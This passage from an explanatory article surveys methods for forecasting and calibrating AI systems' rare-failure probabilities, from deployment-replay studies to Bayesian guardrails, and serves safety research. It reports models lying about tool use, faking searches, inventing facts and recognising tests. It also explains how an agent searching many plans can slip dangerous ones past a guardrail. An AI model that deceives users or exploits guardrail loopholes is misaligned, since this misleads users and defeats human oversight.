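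In the other experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum trained an agent to cross a small grid without entering traps. Most grids had no traps, but about one in 650 was full of them. They measured how far the agent's expected reward fell short of the best possible. After training, the largest shortfall in the deployment set was 3.5 times smaller, and the squared error of the forecast was 14 times smaller.

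Both experiments compared the method with ordinary training that simply reduced the risk on the same tasks. In the password game, ordinary training made the worst prompt just as unlikely to succeed, but it improved the forecast less and changed the model's responses to ordinary chat messages far more. On the grid, it improved the forecast about as much but left a somewhat larger worst-case shortfall. The gain in safety therefore seems to come from reducing the risk on dangerous tasks rather than from predictability itself, and training for predictability reduces that risk only because of the block on harmful updates.

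The benefit was also much smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. In three runs, the typical forecast error fell only from a factor of about 12 to about 9, partly because the forecasts were better to begin with. Both experiments included the rare dangerous tasks in the training pool. A developer can't include a type of failure they don't know about, so the experiments don't show that this training would help with the failures a test is most likely to miss.

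### Forecasts checked against real use

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compares forecasts of models' behaviour with what they did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write another. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After release, the same grader counted them in the new model's real conversations.

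This method counts failures instead of extending a line, so it needs a much larger sample than the Gumbel method. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in total, and made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error over these models as a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

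| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

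Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 12 forecasts were too low and seven were too high. The nine largest errors were all underestimates, and the worst forecast, for the browser trick, was 21 times too low.

Williams and colleagues also tried a forecast that needs no replays, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score across all 20 was no better. Many rates had barely changed between the models, which makes the no-change forecast hard to improve on. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays forecast eight more accurately.

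Across the three releases, replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in harmful content, compared with seven for OpenAI's traditional test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. One reason for the difference may be that models can often recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, but nearly all of the traditional test cases.

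The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the replay program and registered the final forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors remained, which means they came mainly from differences between the replays and the live system, such as how search and other tools responded. With perfectly realistic replays, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Changes in what users asked had a smaller effect, but the models were successive versions of one product. A model with very different abilities could attract different requests.

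Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase given how much chatbot use has changed since then.

The comparison can miss the grader's errors, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the actual rates. If it overlooks a subtle kind of deception, it will do so in both sets of conversations, and the two rates can agree while both are too low.

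OpenAI estimates that the replays can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest applying a form of importance sampling to the replays. That could help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with those that depend on abilities the previous model didn't have.

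## Can a badly calibrated estimate be repaired?

Engineers can repair a badly calibrated estimate if they can observe enough of the failures it predicts. For rare failures, repair methods either have too little data or replace the probability with a weaker claim, such as an upper limit on the average failure rate. A repair can also stop working when the environment or the system changes.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

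The cheapest repair leaves the predictor alone and passes its output through a correction curve. Engineers fit the curve to cases with known outcomes.

Platt scaling, named after John Platt, uses a curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. In a common version, an estimate $p$ becomes a corrected estimate $p'$ that satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

where $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of failure. Suppose a coding agent fails half the tasks for which it states a 20% chance of failure, and 80% of those for which it states 50%. The curve that fits has $a = 1$ and $b = \ln 4$, which multiplies all the odds by four. A stated 5% then becomes 17%.

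Isotonic regression assumes only that the failure rate never falls as the estimate rises. It sorts the cases by their estimates and merges neighbouring groups wherever the group with the higher estimates failed less often. Each case's new estimate is the observed failure rate of its group. Predictor C in the robot example gave wet trips a 50% chance of failure and dry trips 5%. Isotonic regression would change these to 10% and 0%, which are predictor B's forecasts, and the Brier score would fall from 0.0273 to 0.0090.

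Neither method would help predictor A, which gave every trip 1%, because equal estimates stay equal after recalibration. A rising curve also keeps unequal estimates in the same order, so recalibration can't add discrimination. This is why Platt scaling did little to help reviewers choose between the coding agents' patches, and why distributional critics had almost no predictive power after recalibration.

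Both methods also need failures in the range they correct. Suppose a robot drops nothing on 3,000 trips whose estimated failure probabilities were all below 0.1%. Isotonic regression would change all those estimates to zero, although the true failure rate could be as high as 0.1%.

Platt scaling would give an estimate for such trips, but only by extending a curve fitted to riskier ones. In the coding example, it would change a stated one in a million to four in a million. If the true value of $a$ were 0.9 instead of 1, the corrected figure for a stated 20% would be 53.5% instead of 50%, a difference that a test of 200 tasks could easily fail to detect. But the corrected figure for a stated one in a million would be 16 in a million instead of four in a million.

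Importance sampling could supply more failures, but few of a kind that the tester doesn't expect.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because it changes the predictor itself. Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt does not increase the reward.

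Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to this reward. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer is correct. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out as

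$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating $q = p$, which gives a reward of $p^2$. This reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model has no reason to give a worse answer just because its correctness is easier to forecast.

The logarithmic score would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Under that score, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns a reward of zero, while an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being correct has a negative expected reward, even if the model states that chance exactly.

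Damani and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, after removing paragraphs that it needed to answer some of them. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, which ranged from trivia to maths and science:

| Source of the confidence | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
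| Ordinary training and a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model with ordinary training answered 63% of the similar questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as 100% confidence in every answer would give. The model trained with RLCR was almost as accurate, at 62.1%.

RLCR also has the model write about its uncertainty before it gives a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the ordinary model wrote about its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without that step.

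Training a model to be calibrated requires someone to mark its answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers could reduce many faults in language models by training them to give consistent answers, often without an answer key. They note that calibration is different, because a model can't check on its own whether its answers were correct.

### Training an agent on the outcome of a whole task

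In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara used a similar reward for agents. A Qwen2.5-7B agent did household tasks in ALFWorld and stated at every step how likely the run was to succeed. The training program scored each forecast against the run's final outcome. Training lasted 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four tasks.

Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, which reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without making the agent less successful. But the agent failed about 80% of its runs, and much of the improvement came from learning this base rate. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that stated 6% at every step would have had an ECE near zero.

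The agent also became better at recognizing hard tasks. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, before the agent had any feedback, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

However, it didn't get detectably better at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. This comparison is imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both kinds of attempt before and after training. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did get better at this in the early part of a run, but the improvement disappeared over the full run. Such an agent could help a company decide which tasks to give to a person, but it might not detect that an attempt was going wrong.

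### Batches without a failure

This training would provide much less to learn from if failures were rare. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, Hathidara's batches of 24 runs would contain no failures 99.8% of the time, and there would be a 75% chance of no failures in all 2,880 training runs.

Running more attempts would help, but the Brier score barely penalizes a forecast of zero when the risk is very small. The agent also has to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so under the plain Brier reward it does best by reporting a 0% chance of failure whenever the true risk is below 0.5%.

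Two of Hathidara's four versions include a small bonus that keeps the forecasts from collapsing to 0% or 100%. With the plain Brier reward and this bonus, an agent that almost never fails gets the highest reward by stating a 14% chance of failure. The two versions with the bonus ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the other two.

Developers could give failures more weight in training, but this pushes the forecast that scores best in training above the true probability. If each failure counts 100 times as much as a success, the best-scoring forecast for a risk of one in 10,000 is about 1%. Developers would then have to convert the forecasts back, and the result would still depend on a handful of failures.

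### Training forecasts for extreme weather

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the tail of weather forecasts directly. They studied three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 stations in the UK, using three models of increasing flexibility. All three forecast strong winds badly after ordinary training.

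The poor calibration was partly due to chance. When Wessel and colleagues trained the same neural network 100 times from different random starting points, the overall accuracy hardly varied, but some of the networks were reasonably calibrated for strong winds while others were badly miscalibrated.

They tried two changes to the training. One added a penalty for tail miscalibration, which covers both how often strong winds occur and how strong they are. The other kept the usual score, the CRPS, but gave errors above 12.5 metres per second six times as much weight as errors below it. The table shows how miscalibration changed on new data:

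| Model | Change to the training | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Penalty | −65% | +187% |
| Linear model | Extra weight | −45% | +14% |
| Neural network | Penalty | −2% | +16% |
| Neural network | Extra weight | −49% | −10% |
| Generative network | Penalty | −57% | +42% |
| Generative network | Extra weight | −49% | −1% |

The linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with, so the 187% increase in its overall miscalibration was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in its tail. Giving extra weight to strong winds was the more reliable repair, since it roughly halved tail miscalibration in every model with little downside.

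These winds weren't very rare, however. About one measurement in 40 exceeded the threshold, and Wessel and colleagues didn't have enough data to study much higher thresholds. Their training period covered 21 months, or at most about 79,000 daily measurements across all the stations. A threshold exceeded once in 10,000 measurements would be exceeded only about eight times in that period, and several of those measurements might come from the same storm.

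### Limits instead of probabilities

Another approach leaves the estimate uncalibrated and tests the decisions based on it. Lin and Bansal (2023) did this in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* for a network that rates how safe each starting position is for a system such as three simulated cars that must not collide. Positions rated above a threshold form the supposed safe set.

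They draw $N$ positions at random from this set, simulate a run from each, and count the failures, $k$. They then choose a small probability of error, $\beta$, and find a limit $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe. If none of the $N$ runs fails, this holds if $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, which gives the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe, an engineer needs about 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 runs in total.

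Lin and Bansal derived the formula in two ways, from scenario optimization and from conformal prediction. Scenario optimization chooses a design that works in nearly all of a random sample of situations, and its theory gives an upper limit on how often the design will fail in new ones. Conformal prediction gives each past case a score and uses the ranking. If a new case comes from the same source as 999 past ones, its chance of having the highest score is at most one in 1,000, provided there are no ties. Lin and Bansal proved that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization.

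The network's ratings don't have to be probabilities, because the guarantee comes from counting failures. In the car simulations, 731 of about 3.7 million runs failed, which puts the failure rate below 0.021% with 90% confidence.

Better ratings still make the verified set larger. Lin and Bansal retrained their networks on simulated outcomes, giving a thousand times as much weight to errors that made a position look too safe. In a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, the original network had no safe set that met a limit of 0.01%, but the retrained network had a sizeable one.

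A limit of 0.1% applies to the average over the whole set, not to the situation the system is in now. In the car example, the simulation has no randomness, so the chance of failure from any one position is either 0% or 100%. The average also depends on how the tester draws the positions. If real traffic leads to the dangerous positions 100 times as often as the test did, a failure rate of 0.1% in the test becomes about 10% on the road. Setting a separate 0.1% limit for each of ten kinds of situation would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

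Engineers can also use conformal prediction to set an alarm on a robot without having seen it fail. They record a warning score, such as how unusual the camera images look, on 99 successful runs, and set the alarm to go off above the fifth-highest score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of triggering it. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because a failing run that looks ordinary to the camera won't trigger the alarm.

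The method can also adjust distributional critics. In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) adjusted the quantiles of a QR-DQN critic towards 90% coverage, meaning that nine in ten training targets should fall within the predicted range. Coverage does not measure how the remaining tenth is distributed, which is where rare disasters would be. They warn that conformal methods alone do poorly on unfamiliar inputs, so they combined theirs with another way of measuring uncertainty.

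### The worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper limit on the probability that a particular action in a particular situation will cause harm. They start with a Bayesian predictor, which assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works, based on the data so far. Each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm.

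Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is about 0.8%, far too low if C is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest prediction among the plausible theories. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. With $\alpha$ at 5%, they keep A and B, and the estimate is 2%. With $\alpha$ at 0.5%, they also keep C, and the estimate is 50%.

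They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate, however much data arrives and whatever the action. The condition is

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the predictor gave the true theory before seeing any data. If there are 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ has to be below about one in 20,000. The predictor must then take even very unlikely theories seriously, and it will often greatly overestimate harm.

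Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simple game with 1,024 possible reward rules. At each step an agent chose one of ten options, and too high a reward caused an explosion. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused explosions but earned little, much like an agent with an overly pessimistic critic. With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail allowed many explosions. Its estimates were still too high for most actions, so a check on how often the method overestimates risk would have missed that they were usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of harm.

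The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a reply to the paper, argues that checking this condition means checking that the predictor's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the guarantee was meant to solve. Bengio and colleagues point out that when the data are independent, the predictor's beliefs can still settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory may be closest because it predicts ordinary events well, and still give a rare disaster far too low a probability.

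One of the co-authors introduced the paper in a forum post with the same title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), and agreed with the likely objection that building such a predictor is the hard part. In the experiment, every probability could be calculated exactly. A real system would have to approximate them with a neural network, which could make the same kinds of error as other learned estimates.

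*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a predictor as a guardrail to check the actions of another AI system. The paper describes why the chance of harm is difficult to calculate in very unusual situations. This chance is the probability of the situation and the harm occurring together, divided by the probability of the situation. If the predictor assigns the situation a probability of practically zero, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The paper suggests that the guardrail could reject such questions, though this might also block harmless actions in new circumstances.

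*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves limits for a related design. The design's guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm with and without the system's answer, and withholds the answer if it raises the log odds of harm too much. This suits rare harms, because a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 1% to 9%. The threshold has to allow for the predictor's errors, so engineers need some idea of how large those errors are for harms they have hardly ever observed.

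### When conditions change

A repaired estimate can become badly calibrated again in a new environment. For example, RLCR's expected calibration error was seven times as high on other sets of questions as on questions like those in its training.

Whether an estimate stays calibrated depends on what has changed. Suppose the robot moves to a house where half of the trips, instead of a tenth, cross a wet floor. Predictor B's estimates of 10% for wet trips and 0% for dry ones are still correct, but predictor A still estimates 1% when the true average is now 5%. If a new floor polish doubles the risk on wet floors, B's estimate for wet trips is wrong too.

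Engineers would notice the effect of the polish quickly, because 100 wet trips would produce about 20 drops instead of 10. But if a failure rate rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, the first failure would take about 100,000 trips on average. Even one failure would be weak evidence of a change, because at the old rate the chance of at least one failure in that many trips was already about 10%.

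Updating the policy causes a similar problem, because a failure probability applies to one policy. Suppose a developer updates a robot every week and can't assume that each new version is at least as safe as the last. Each version then needs three million runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, or about 156 million runs a year.

Calibration is hardest to repair when an agent searches for actions that the estimator wrongly rates as safe. Suppose a guardrail blocks all but one in 10,000 dangerous plans. It will almost certainly block a single dangerous plan chosen at random, but an agent that tries up to 50,000 different ones has a 99.3% chance of getting one through. The agent doesn't have to intend any harm, because training that rewards it for getting plans approved can have the same effect.

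Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem for their own method. In *GSAI Seminar November 2024*, Lummis (2024) announced a talk in which Bengio would also ask whether training the estimator could create loopholes that make harm look less likely.

A correction curve can't close these loopholes, because it can't separate a dangerous plan from a safe one with the same estimate. Developers can add the dangerous plans that the estimator missed to its training data, but the agent can then search for new ones. After each round of training, developers would have to measure the failure rate again on the plans the agent chooses.
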